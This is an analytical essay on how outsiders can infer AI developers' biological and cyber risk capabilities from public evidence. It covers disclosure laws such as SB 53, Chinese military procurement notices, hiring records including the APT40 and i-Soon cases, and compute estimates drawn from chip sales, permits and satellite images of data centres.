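Recent safety laws are the only ones here that require developers to address biological and cyber risks directly. They divide what developers must publish from what only officials may see:

| Law | What the public sees | What only officials see |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The developer's framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a report with each new frontier model that summarises its risk assessments | Summaries of risks from models used inside the company, usually every three months, and reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days |
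| EU AI Act duties for general-purpose models, in force since August 2025 | A summary of the training data and, where needed to assess or reduce risk, shortened safety frameworks and model reports from companies that signed the code of practice | Technical documentation on request, serious-incident reports and the signatories' full frameworks and model reports |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | The developer's safety framework | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours |

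California and Illinois both have laws on safety disclosure (Illinois's is SB 315), but incident reports in California are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised annual summary of them. An outsider might therefore learn that several incidents occurred in a year, but not which developers had them.

The legal definitions also affect what a developer has to examine. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A biological risk can qualify if the model gives expert-level help to someone making or releasing a weapon, but a cyber risk qualifies only if the model carries out the attack without meaningful human oversight. A developer could therefore comply with this part of the law without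 examining whether its model makes human hackers far more effective. The EU's code of practice is broader, because signatories must also assess whether a model could help people carry out large-scale cyberattacks.

These laws do not cover most specialised biological tools. SB 53 applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, trained its genome model Evo 2 with about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fiftieth of SB 53's compute threshold, though above the 10²³ FLOP threshold for biological models in the revoked US executive order of October 2023. Outsiders can therefore learn about a few large chatbots from filings under these laws, but almost nothing about biological design tools.

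SB 53 lets developers redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. Readers learn more from a redaction than from a paper that is never published, because they know that something is missing and the developer's stated reason for withholding it.

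If a developer blacks out two pages on virology tests and cites public safety, the pages may contain alarming results or just difficult questions that the developer wants to reuse. An outsider can't tell which from the redaction alone, but a regulator with the full text can. The redaction would be more informative if the developer had published the equivalent pages for its previous model.

### The confidential US testing framework

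A US executive order of June 2026 asked AI developers to give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the models by the start of August, but kept it confidential. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the developers have to publish the results or disclose who took part.

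The White House also would not disclose who had seen its AI framework or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework as a test of hacking ability. Because its contents are secret, outsiders can't tell whether it also covers biology.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that his company submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". His statement shows that OpenAI took part, but not what the testers found. When outsiders don't know whether a model was tested, they can't conclude from a developer's silence that it has something to hide. Economists call that inference unravelling. It works if everyone knows that a result exists and can be disclosed truthfully at no cost, because a developer with reassuring results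 would then want to announce them, and people would assume the worst of one that didn't.

Publishing a list of the developers whose models were tested would make silence about the results much more informative, without revealing any results. In an invented example, 100 developers have one model each, 50 of the models are worrying, and developers announce every reassuring result and no worrying one. If everyone knows that all 100 models were tested, a silent developer certainly has a worrying model. If only half of the worrying models and half of the reassuring ones were tested, and outsiders don't know which, 75 developers stay silent and 50 of them have worrying models, so the probability that a silent developer has a worrying model is 67%. If only one in ten were tested, it is about 53%, barely above the initial 50%. Real developers may also keep quiet about good results.

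The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, now called CAISSI, has also stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why its reports on AI systems had stopped. Because the centre has stopped publishing all its research, the lack of a report on a particular model is little evidence about that model.

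Six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a separate White House accord in September. They agreed to internal controls on cyber, biological and chemical risks and to an independent external auditor, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so outsiders would need published audits to know whether the companies had complied.

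### Chinese military procurement

A government that wants to buy something on the open market has to describe it to potential sellers. In the United States, federal agencies report most contracts to a public database, where the Defense Department's entries appear after a 90-day delay. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) also publishes some of its tenders and contract awards, and researchers at CSET have used them to study what the PLA wants from AI.

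McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and language models to find the notices and extract the bidders, winners and prices, and checked part of the output by hand. "AI-related" covered anything that supports AI or autonomous systems, including drones, robots, data processing and virtual reality. An earlier CSET study examined nearly 350 contracts from 2020. The two studies gathered contracts differently, so comparing their totals can't show how fast Chinese military AI grew.

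The later study found 1,560 winners among 3,789 bidders. McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts:

| Type of supplier | Total value of contracts | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

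Companies reporting no state ownership made up 243 of the 338 suppliers and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. But most of the top suppliers had strong links to the defence sector. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92 contracts, and the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group won 90. The finding about newer companies relies on self-reported ownership, and McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many of these companies almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. The most successful of them, iFlytek Digital, separated from the speech-recognition company iFlytek in 2021, but iFlytek executives remained among its owners.

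Awards rose from 1,039 in May to December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. The study reports a 16% increase, but its counts give about 20%. Notices from January to April 2023 are missing, so the full years can't be compared.

The 2,090 notices that give a price add up to $535.5 million over two years, which is small next to the several hundred billion dollars China's military spends each year. The average is about $256,000 per contract, enough for a prototype or a research project but not for a major weapons system. The dataset contains no classified documents, and the most sensitive purchases are the least likely to appear in it, so the modest total is not good evidence that the PLA spends little on AI.

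*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a follow-up published in February, covers what the PLA asked for rather than what it bought. The researchers used a language model to translate more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the same two years and read a large subset themselves, concentrating on command, communications, cyber and intelligence.

The cyber requests include software to find hidden backdoors and an "active cyber defense" platform that would lure intruders into decoy systems and trace where they came from. Another request was for AI to test encryption methods, apparently including MISTY1, a standard the Japanese government used until 2013. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA might want to read old intercepted messages as well as secure its own. Their list includes some cyber requests that never mention AI but involve collecting large amounts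 of data, so it may overstate how much AI the PLA wanted for cyber.

The examples from biology are fewer and look defensive. One request is for a language-model system to watch the internet for early signs of an outbreak, and another is for a "pathogen monitoring and early warning algorithm". Any public-health agency might want the same tools. These requests are weak evidence of interest in disease surveillance and even weaker evidence of interest in biological weapons. The small number of requests is not reassuring, because nobody would advertise a weapons project that an international treaty bans.

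A request shows what the buyer wants, not that anyone can supply it, and suggests that the buyer did not have a satisfactory system at the time. A contract award also shows that somebody promised to build the system for a price, but the project can still fail, or the buyer can leave the finished product unused. Probasco and colleagues note that the requests do not reveal whether the proposals led to workable systems. Many requests allowed only three to six months and had small budgets, so the PLA may have expected many of the projects to fail.

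A project can also disappear from public records because it succeeded. McFaul and colleagues point out that a company that performs well on a public contract may then gain access to invitation-only contracts. If a university wins a public contract for software that finds vulnerabilities and no further notice appears, the software may have failed, or it may have worked so well that the army bought the next version in secret. Public procurement data therefore cover early experiments better than systems in service.

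The PLA could plant a false tender, but a convincing one would attract real bidders and waste the time of companies it needs. Faking thousands would be much harder than publishing a few misleading papers. Removing genuine tenders is comparatively easy. The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online, and the researchers don't cite individual documents because the material is sensitive, so others can't readily check how they interpreted a particular request. Anyone who relies on procurement notices has to save copies when they appear.

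### Reporting dangerous capabilities to governments

Most of these filings reach the public late or omit what a defender most needs to know. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes a way to get that information to the US government sooner. A developer or independent researcher who found a dangerous capability would report it to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass important reports to agencies and companies that could respond, before the capability became widely available. Some reports would be mandatory and others voluntary. The proposal adapts the practice of reporting software flaws privately.

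The main objection is that a report can spread hazardous information. To show that a model can help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, a researcher may need to include the prompts, the model's answers and an expert's reasons for thinking the method would work. Every agency that receives a copy could leak it, and a central collection would attract foreign spies. Governments have lost such material before. In 2017 the Shadow Brokers, a hacking group, published tools stolen from the US National Security Agency, and other attackers used one of them in WannaCry, a worm that disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch two months before WannaCry spread, but many organisations had not installed it.

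The objection is weaker in cyber than in biology. A software patch limits the damage from a leak, while defenders against a biological threat might need years to develop a vaccine or improve the screening of DNA orders. But if developers told no one outside, each would have to judge the danger alone, and officials might learn of a capability only after someone had misused it.

A reasonable compromise would be to separate the warning from the method. A first report in biology could name the model, the broad type of capability and how confident the testers were, while the prompts and answers stayed with the developer. A few cleared specialists could then examine the details on the developer's premises. Officials would lose some ability to check the claim quickly, and a hostile reader could learn where to look from even a vague warning. But a leaked report would do far less damage than a leak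 from a shared archive of methods.

Coordinated disclosure would not by itself help people outside government, because the reports would be confidential. But the coordinator could publish separate quarterly counts of the reports it received for biology and cyber. These would be more useful than the single total for patent secrecy orders, though a rise could mean either that models had become more dangerous or that more people were testing them.

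## What does hiring reveal?

An employer that wants good applicants has to describe the work and the skills it needs, sometimes in more detail than it would give investors, although no rules govern job advertisements the way securities rules govern a prospectus. It has to give this description before the new employee starts, so hiring is one of the earlier signs of what an organisation plans to do.

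### Turning advertisements and profiles into data

Job advertisements show whom an employer wants to hire, and profiles on sites such as LinkedIn show who already works there. Analysts use software to collect advertisements from employers' careers pages and from job boards. Some careers pages provide the details in machine-readable form. For example, the record for Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Life Sciences* (2026) includes a job number, the department, the salary range, and the date and time of first publication (2 June 2026). Analysts then remove duplicates, sort the advertisements by skill using keywords or a language model, and match each employer's name, aliases and subsidiaries to a single company.

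The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which works with CSET, used LinkedIn profiles instead. According to the documentation for ETO's *Private-Sector AI Indicators*, a dataset covering hundreds of companies, the data firm Revelio Labs gathers public profiles and assigns each person's job to one of 1,000 standard roles. From these, CSET researchers picked out by hand 111 highly technical roles, such as software engineer, and 26 that were less clearly technical. People in the 111 roles count as technical staff, while people in the other 26 count only if they also have a technical degree.

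ETO defines an "AI worker" more narrowly, as someone whose role directly involves data science or technical research. If the job requires an undergraduate degree, the person's degree must be in computer science, computer engineering or electrical engineering, and if it requires a doctorate, the doctorate must be related to AI.

This definition would probably exclude a virologist who writes biology tests for an AI company, because her doctorate is not in a qualifying subject. It could also exclude many professional hackers. The count may be a fair measure of a company's AI workforce, but it is a weak indicator of expertise in biology or cyber.

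The data also have large gaps. LinkedIn members write their own profiles, and some people have none. China and Russia block the site, although a local version operated in China from 2021 to 2023. ETO advises "extreme caution" with workforce figures for companies outside the United States. The dataset counts each company's AI workers and technical staff at only one point, late 2024, so it can't show when a company began to hire. Tracking staff movements, such as virologists leaving a university for an AI company, requires the job histories on individual profiles. ETO archived the dataset in May 2026.

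### Weapons specialists at AI companies

In early 2026 Anthropic advertised for a specialist in chemical weapons and explosives, and OpenAI for a researcher on biological and chemical risks. The OpenAI job paid up to $455,000, according to The Jerusalem Post. Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) described such hiring as an effort to keep language models from helping users make dangerous weapons.

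The companies' explanation is probably true, but a developer might hire the same people to build safeguards, to test how dangerous its models are, or to make the models better at biology and chemistry. The wording of a job advertisement often fits all three purposes. The first duty in Anthropic's *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* (2026) is to design and implement ways of evaluating what AI models can do in chemical weapons, explosives synthesis and energetic materials. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Biology & Life Sciences* advertises a job that exists to improve the model, yet its first duty is almost word for word the same, except that the subject is biological research.

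An analyst can just as easily mistake risk measurement for capability work. In its advertisement for *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks*, OpenAI asks for engineers who can "push the boundaries of our frontier models", but the duties are all about measuring risk. The advertisement does not require any knowledge of biology or chemistry, so an analyst who searched for biologists would miss it. Someone who searched for phrases about advancing models would find it but misclassify it.

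Other details in the advertisements do help to separate the purposes:

| Detail | Building safeguards | Testing for danger | Developing capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department | Safeguards, or trust and safety | Preparedness, or investigations | AI research and engineering |
| Use of the results | Usage rules, filters and detection systems | Risk reports, system cards and decisions about a launch | Training objectives and new product features |
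| Telltale duty | Reviewing users' traffic for violations | Playing the attacker, or running a bounty scheme for outside testers | Building practice environments in which the model trains |
| Background wanted | Weapons or explosives defence | Biosecurity, or engineering of tests | Machine learning combined with laboratory or drug research |

The most useful detail in a job posting is what the employee will do with the results. OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* turns findings into risk assessments and recommended next steps, and its *Research Lead, Chemical & Biological Risk* builds a complete set of protections. Anthropic's life sciences scientist, by contrast, improves the model directly through further training. The next most useful detail is the department. Anthropic lists the life sciences job under "AI Research & Engineering", but lists its *Policy Design Manager, Conventional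 Weapons* (2026) under "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)", even though that job asks for experience at places such as weapons manufacturers.

Salary is a poor indicator of dual-use capabilities. The two Anthropic weapons jobs pay $245,000 to $285,000 and its life sciences jobs pay $300,000 to $340,000, but these may just be the going rates for machine-learning engineers.

Even a well-written advertisement describes only the job, and the results of that work can be used for another purpose. For example, a test that scores a model's answers about viruses can be used to train the model by rewarding it for high scores. The Jerusalem Post also mentions a worry that work on safeguards could expose models to more weapons-related data. The details in an advertisement are useful only when the employer is honest, since a developer with something to hide could call the department "Safeguards" or ask for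 a "life scientist".

Inferring a team's purpose from its members' skills is harder in cyber than in biology, because testers and attackers need much the same skills. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* job is on the same Preparedness team as the biological and chemical job, and the team's name is better evidence of its purpose than its members' skills are.

Hiring a weapons specialist is weak evidence that a developer's models are dangerous. The largest developers need these specialists for the risk assessments that laws such as California's SB 53 require, whether or not the results are alarming.

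### Hainan Xiandun

In cyber, job advertisements helped expose a suspected state hacking operation. Hainan Xiandun, a technology company on the Chinese island of Hainan, advertised for English translators from 2014 to 2018, including on Hainan University's website. In March and April 2018 it also advertised for Cambodian linguists. The Japan Times (2021) observed that these adverts stood out because Chinese technology companies do not usually recruit Cambodian speakers.

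That July, the American security company FireEye reported that a hacking group had broken into Cambodian government bodies that oversaw elections, shortly before the national election on 29 July. The group is now generally known as APT40. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a well-resourced hacking group, often one working for a state.) FireEye found that the group had used an internet address in Hainan.

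In January 2020 Intrusion Truth, an anonymous group that publishes the names of suspected Chinese state hackers, linked the job advertisements to the attacks. It had searched Hainan for companies recruiting people with offensive hacking skills and found five that described themselves in the same words. It had then found eight more through shared phone numbers and addresses, according to CyberScoop's *Latest ‘Intrusion Truth’ data dump peels back layers on Chinese front companies*. One company wanted applicants with a record of sharing exploits and experience writing code for Windows Trojans.

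One of the phone numbers belonged to a computer science professor at Hainan University who had served in the Chinese military, according to SC Media's *APT40 hacking group linked to 13 alleged front companies in Hainan, China*. Another appeared in an advertisement beside the name "Mr Chen", but Intrusion Truth traced it to a Hainan resident called Ding Xiaoyang. In its post, which Malware News reproduced, Intrusion Truth concluded that Hainan Xiandun was APT40.

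Some of the individual advertisements were much stronger evidence than others. Many ordinary companies hire penetration testers, who attack a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, and CyberScoop noted that Bloomberg and Amazon were advertising for them at the time. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 1,000 Chinese security companies is a front, and that 60% of fronts and 50% of ordinary companies advertise for penetration testers. Such an advertisement would raise the probability that a company is a front from 0.1% to only 0.12%. If 10% of fronts but only 0.1% of ordinary companies advertise for Cambodian linguists, an advertisement for those linguists would raise the probability from 0.1% to about 9%. The company would still probably be innocent even after such an unusual advertisement, so Intrusion Truth also needed the shared wording and phone numbers.

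The advertisements linked the companies to one another and to particular people. Intrusion Truth linked the companies to APT40 using FireEye's technical evidence and the match between the languages in the advertisements and the countries under attack, because the advertisements alone could not establish that link.

The first check came in 2021, when a US grand jury indicted four Chinese nationals. The indictment names Ding as an officer of the Hainan branch of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency, and describes Hainan Xiandun as a front company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Chinese Nationals Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged* adds that universities allegedly helped find hackers and linguists, and that staff at one university helped with the company's payroll and benefits. The group's alleged targets included research on Ebola, Marburg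 and tularemia.

No court has tested these allegations. The indictment also may not be fully independent of Intrusion Truth, since American investigators could read its posts. But the posts probably weren't their only source, because job advertisements would not show who ran the payroll.

Press reporting in 2022 provided a second check. ThePrint, summarising a Financial Times investigation, reported that the recruitment had targeted about 140 potential translators, mostly recent graduates, and that their application tests included documents from US government agencies. The advertisements did not describe the work. China's embassy in London called the report "sheer nonsense" (Gale, 2022, *Report of campus espionage rubbished*).

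Recruitment continued after the exposure. The Financial Times article *Chinese hackers kept up hiring drive despite FBI indictment* reports that Hainan Tengyuan, one of the linked companies, was still advertising for translators in March 2022, at about $2,000 a month. An organisation that has to recruit strangers can't easily stop advertising, though it can disguise the advertisements.

The case looks like a clear success for the method, except that outsiders can't tell how Intrusion Truth chose Hainan or whether it had private information. The group has kept its identity secret, as Zero Day's *Unmasking China's State Hackers* points out. If the group already knew that Hainan Xiandun was a front, the advertisements helped it make a public case but did not lead it to the company. Intrusion Truth also published 21 months after the last Cambodian advertisements. Those advertisements had appeared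 three or four months before the election, but they gave no public warning because nobody had published the connection.

### What the i-Soon leak added

In February 2024, someone anonymously posted internal documents from i-Soon, a Chinese security contractor, on GitHub. Two employees confirmed the leak, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), and experts quoted in Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024) believed the documents were genuine. China's foreign ministry said it was "not aware" of the case.

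The leaked documents showed what outsiders usually have to infer. The company had roughly 70 employees and three subsidiaries, according to HarfangLab, a French security firm. Its customers between 2020 and 2022 were mostly provincial and city authorities, especially local police, according to the contract ledger and conversations reviewed by KELA, another security firm. Hotham and Teng (2024) describe lists of what appeared to be Thai and British government departments, a document about software for getting into a target's Outlook email, and arguments between an employee and a supervisor over salaries.

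Before the leak, a careful outsider could have learned from public sources who ran i-Soon and which ministries it served, and could have suspected that it hacked for them. In 2021 the Sichuan provincial government named i-Soon one of its top 30 information-security companies. KELA notes that the company's website listed it as a certified provider to the ministries of public security and state security. In October 2023, four months before the leak, the blog Natto Thoughts examined the chief executive's past in an early Chinese hacktivist group and the company's links to the hacking group APT41.

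Outsiders could not have learned from these traces how good i-Soon was. Even the leaked documents give a mixed picture. The Stack's *Tools, gripes of contractor working for China's Ministry of Public Security dumped* describes presentations in which i-Soon boasted of breaching or targeting India's defence ministry, NATO and Britain's National Crime Agency, but also staff complaints about pay and slow product development. Sales presentations tend to exaggerate and unhappy employees may be unfair, so the truth is probably somewhere in between.

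i-Soon also had only seventy people, which is tiny for a technology company. A ranking by headcount would have put it near the bottom, even though it claimed access to networks in many countries.

### Where hiring data mislead

A job advertisement does not prove that the company hired anyone. One job board dates OpenAI's research lead position to 23 September 2025 and labels it as live, but the label shows only that the advertisement was still online. A company that leaves an advertisement up for months may be struggling to fill the job, want several people or have forgotten to take it down. Reposting also inflates counts and makes dates unreliable. Three job sites give different dates for Anthropic's chemical weapons advertisement (13 January, 1 April and 28 April 2026). An analyst who counted all three listings would record steady hiring when there may have been only one vacancy.

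Job boards also introduce errors into the text. One lists JavaScript, Python and Node.js as the required skills for Anthropic's chemical weapons job, so software that relied on those labels would classify it as web development. In a reworded copy of OpenAI's researcher advertisement, the work involves machine-learning models that predict biological and chemical risks, whereas in the original it involves testing OpenAI's own models. Titles can mislead even when the text is accurate. Another advertisement for Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Life Sciences* describes a research programme that may include laboratory experiments, while the June 2026 advertisement is about software and training. That difference matters to biosecurity analysts, who can find it only in the full text. As with procurement notices, analysts should save the original as soon as it appears.

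Much sensitive recruitment never appears on a public website. A security official told the Financial Times that Chinese hacking groups find students through university sponsorships and hacking competitions. Government agencies such as the CIA advertise openly, but their adverts for classified posts can omit the project and the skills that would identify it. When a company recruits quietly, investigators have to use other evidence. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that in August 2026 Intrusion Truth used company filings, software records, patents and military procurement documents to link Guangdong Chanming, a firm with no obvious public-facing business, to covert networking tools.

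Employee counts also miss contractors. A count of staff at China's Ministry of Public Security would have left out i-Soon's hackers. AI companies use outside experts too. OpenAI's biosafety specialist manages external researchers who are paid to find ways around its safeguards, so the company can draw on far more biologists than it employs.

Some job advertisements are fake. The Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets* warns that Chinese intelligence officers pose as recruiters for invented companies and advertise on sites such as LinkedIn and Indeed. In 2026 the FBI seized 13 fake consulting and nonprofit websites that it believed Chinese intelligence had used to recruit Americans with security clearances. Less than a month later, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, found another network of suspicious consulting sites. FDD (2026) lists three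 that looked nearly identical. Anyone who took such advertisements at face value would wrongly infer that demand for policy analysts was growing. Forgers also tend to reuse text, and FDD (2025) connected an earlier group of sites partly through identical job descriptions, much as Intrusion Truth had done in Hainan.

AI may be the most serious long-term problem for this indicator because it weakens the link between headcount and output. Hainan Xiandun attracted attention partly because it advertised for people who could read Cambodian. A similar group today could have a language model translate much of what it stole and might never place the advertisement. Software agents can also replace some of the hackers. Mythos Preview produced 181 working Firefox exploits, which would once have taken skilled people a great deal of time. If a unit stops hiring, an analyst therefore can't tell from vacancies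 alone whether it has lost interest or automated the work.

### Direction, timing and level

Hiring best reveals what an organisation wants to do next. Anthropic's advertisements for life scientists indicated that it was trying to make its models better at biology, and the company confirms that it is building training environments and evaluations to improve Claude's performance on scientific tasks. The Cambodian advertisements likewise pointed to a particular country.

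Job advertisements are also fairly good evidence of when the interest began, provided that the analyst has the original publication date. The first advertisement of its kind is the most useful, since later ones may only replace people who left. However, its date is only the latest point at which the interest could have begun, because the organisation may have moved its own staff onto the work months earlier.

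Hiring reveals least about the level of capability an organisation has reached. OpenAI wants its biosafety specialist to have at least eight years of technical experience with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, but that requirement describes the applicant, not the model. A vacancy may even mean that the employer still lacks the skill. A developer whose model has just alarmed its testers could publish much the same advertisement as one that is setting up its first safety team.

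## What do compute purchases and data centres reveal?

A developer needs tens of thousands of AI chips to train a leading general-purpose model. These chips cost billions of dollars, use as much electricity as a medium-sized city and need cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images. Outsiders can therefore estimate a developer's computing power (compute) better than most other things about it.

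To infer a dangerous capability from compute, an analyst must work out who bought the chips, where they are, how much power they draw, how large a model they could train and what that model could do. Each step adds uncertainty, and judging what the model could do adds the most.

### Chip sales and customs records

Chip companies do not consistently disclose how many AI chips they sell, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, so outsiders have to estimate. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI starts from the revenue in their financial results and divides it among the different chips. The estimate depends on this division because chip prices differ. A company with $10 billion in revenue might have sold 400,000 chips at $25,000 each or 250,000 at $40,000 (both prices are invented). Google has mostly kept its chips, called TPUs, for its own data centres, so there are few sales to start from.

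According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI could not match roughly 4.5 million chips to a named company. It attributed 1.12 million of these to China, and the other 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

Most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives separate estimates of what five of them use. Google owns the whole Omaha site, but Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* still labels the likely user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative".

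Analysts can use customs and export records to trace individual shipments across borders, which they can't do with revenue figures. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. In a single criminal case, American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, almost 200 times as much. Customs records are therefore better evidence of smuggling routes than of the amount smuggled.

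### Permits and satellite images

Permit applications also indicate roughly how much power a data centre will use. A builder normally needs an air-quality permit for backup diesel generators, and the application states how many there will be and how large they are. Epoch AI uses their total capacity to estimate the site's peak power, but cross-checks the estimate because the largest new sites increasingly have much less backup capacity than they would need at full load.

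Satellite images show what the company has built so far. Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes the cooling equipment as the hardest to hide.

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so an analyst can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. Images of one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, puts their cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which implies almost exactly the same capacity.

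The method can also produce large errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. It has since refined the model and expects its estimates of IT power (the power that reaches the computers, excluding cooling) to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value in 80% of cases. The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside. Others may struggle to repeat the work because Epoch AI publishes its method without explaining in detail how to interpret the images, according to FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

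Permits and newly cleared land appear months or years before the chips arrive, so they give an observer more warning than papers or patents do. But plans can change, as when Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025.

### How much of the world's compute is in the data

In November 2026, Epoch AI's database listed 96 AI data centres with a combined IT power of 15.1 GW. Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI compute in early December, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide because nobody knows the world total precisely.

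An earlier dataset covered much less. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on 500 systems from company announcements, existing lists and automated web searches that returned more than 20,000 pages. They estimate that these systems represent 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

Within that sample, the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025, while their cost and power needs doubled every year. Companies' share of total capacity rose from about 40% to 80%. In March 2025, the United States hosted about 75% of the capacity and China about 15%.

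Coverage also varied greatly between companies. The dataset included about 43% of the chips that Meta was thought to own but none of Apple's, even though public reports credited Apple with 180,000 H100s. Pilz and colleagues avoid ranking companies by their entries, since the ranking would partly reflect how much each company seeks publicity. They are more confident in the shares held by each country and by the public and private sectors, because they could check the country shares against other data and the shift to private ownership was too large to be an artefact.

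### A 100 MW site, worked through

Suppose that permits and images show a 100 MW site, that it contains only Nvidia H100s, and that each chip needs 1.3 kW once its share of the servers and cooling is included. The site then holds:

100,000 kW ÷ 1.3 kW ≈ 77,000 chips

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in AI training. In practice a training run achieves perhaps 40% of that. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the site could therefore perform:

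77,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is more than the 10²⁶ FLOP at which California's SB 53 begins to apply, and roughly ten times what OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4 in 2023. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb of about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, including cooling, such a site would cost about $3 billion. A listed company would find it hard to keep that much spending out of its accounts.

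The answer changes if any of the assumptions do:

| Assumption changed | Computation in 90 days |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Each chip needs 1.56 kW | 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| The power estimate is wrong by a factor of 1.4 | 1.7 to 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| The developer trains in 8-bit precision | 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| The chips are as efficient as those Epoch AI expects at Google Omaha in 2028 | about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
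| The final training run uses a tenth of the site | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The figure of 1.56 kW per chip comes from Pilz and colleagues' formula, which multiplies a chip's rated power (700 watts for an H100) by 2.03 to include the rest of the server and network, and by 1.10 to include cooling and other losses. Using this figure lowers the estimate for the site to about 64,000 chips. It may be the better figure, since xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and an estimated 300 MW, also uses about 1.5 kW per chip.

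The type of chip matters more than the exact wattage when estimating a site's computing capacity. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana has the highest IT power in Epoch AI's database, at 1,037 MW, and an estimated 818,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has more computing capacity, about 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, with only 946 MW. Epoch AI can't see inside the buildings, so it often has to infer the chip type from what the owner was buying in the previous quarter.

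A more serious problem, reflected in the last row of the table, is that a training run may use only a fraction of a site's computing power. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned systems consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed. The remaining capacity could have gone to experiments, smaller models or answering customers' questions. So 2.4 × 10²⁶ is roughly the most computation this site could do in 90 days, and a poor estimate of how much it did.

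A developer could exceed it by training a model on chips at several campuses at once, as Google DeepMind and OpenAI have done, or by letting the run continue for six months.

The final step, from training compute to capability, has no comparable formula. An analyst can say that the site could produce a general-purpose model on the scale of the leading ones. Such models tend to be good at many things, including, since 2026, finding software flaws. But how good a model is at a particular task also depends on the developer's data, algorithms and later training, which satellite images don't show. An analyst could not have predicted from an estimate of Anthropic's chips how much better Mythos Preview would be than its predecessor at writing exploits.

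### Biological design tools and the 10²³ threshold

The 100 MW site could perform the 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP that went into training the genome model Evo 2 in less than a day. A developer with less to spend would need more time or fewer operations, and the table shows how few chips are enough for a 90-day run at 40% of peak speed. It assumes 1.56 kW per chip, so that the 100 MW site holds about 64,000:

| Training run | H100s needed for 90 days | Power | Time on the 100 MW site |
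|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | about 32 | 0.05 MW | about an hour |
| Evo 2, 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | about 640 | 1 MW | 22 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | about 32,000 | 50 MW | 45 days |

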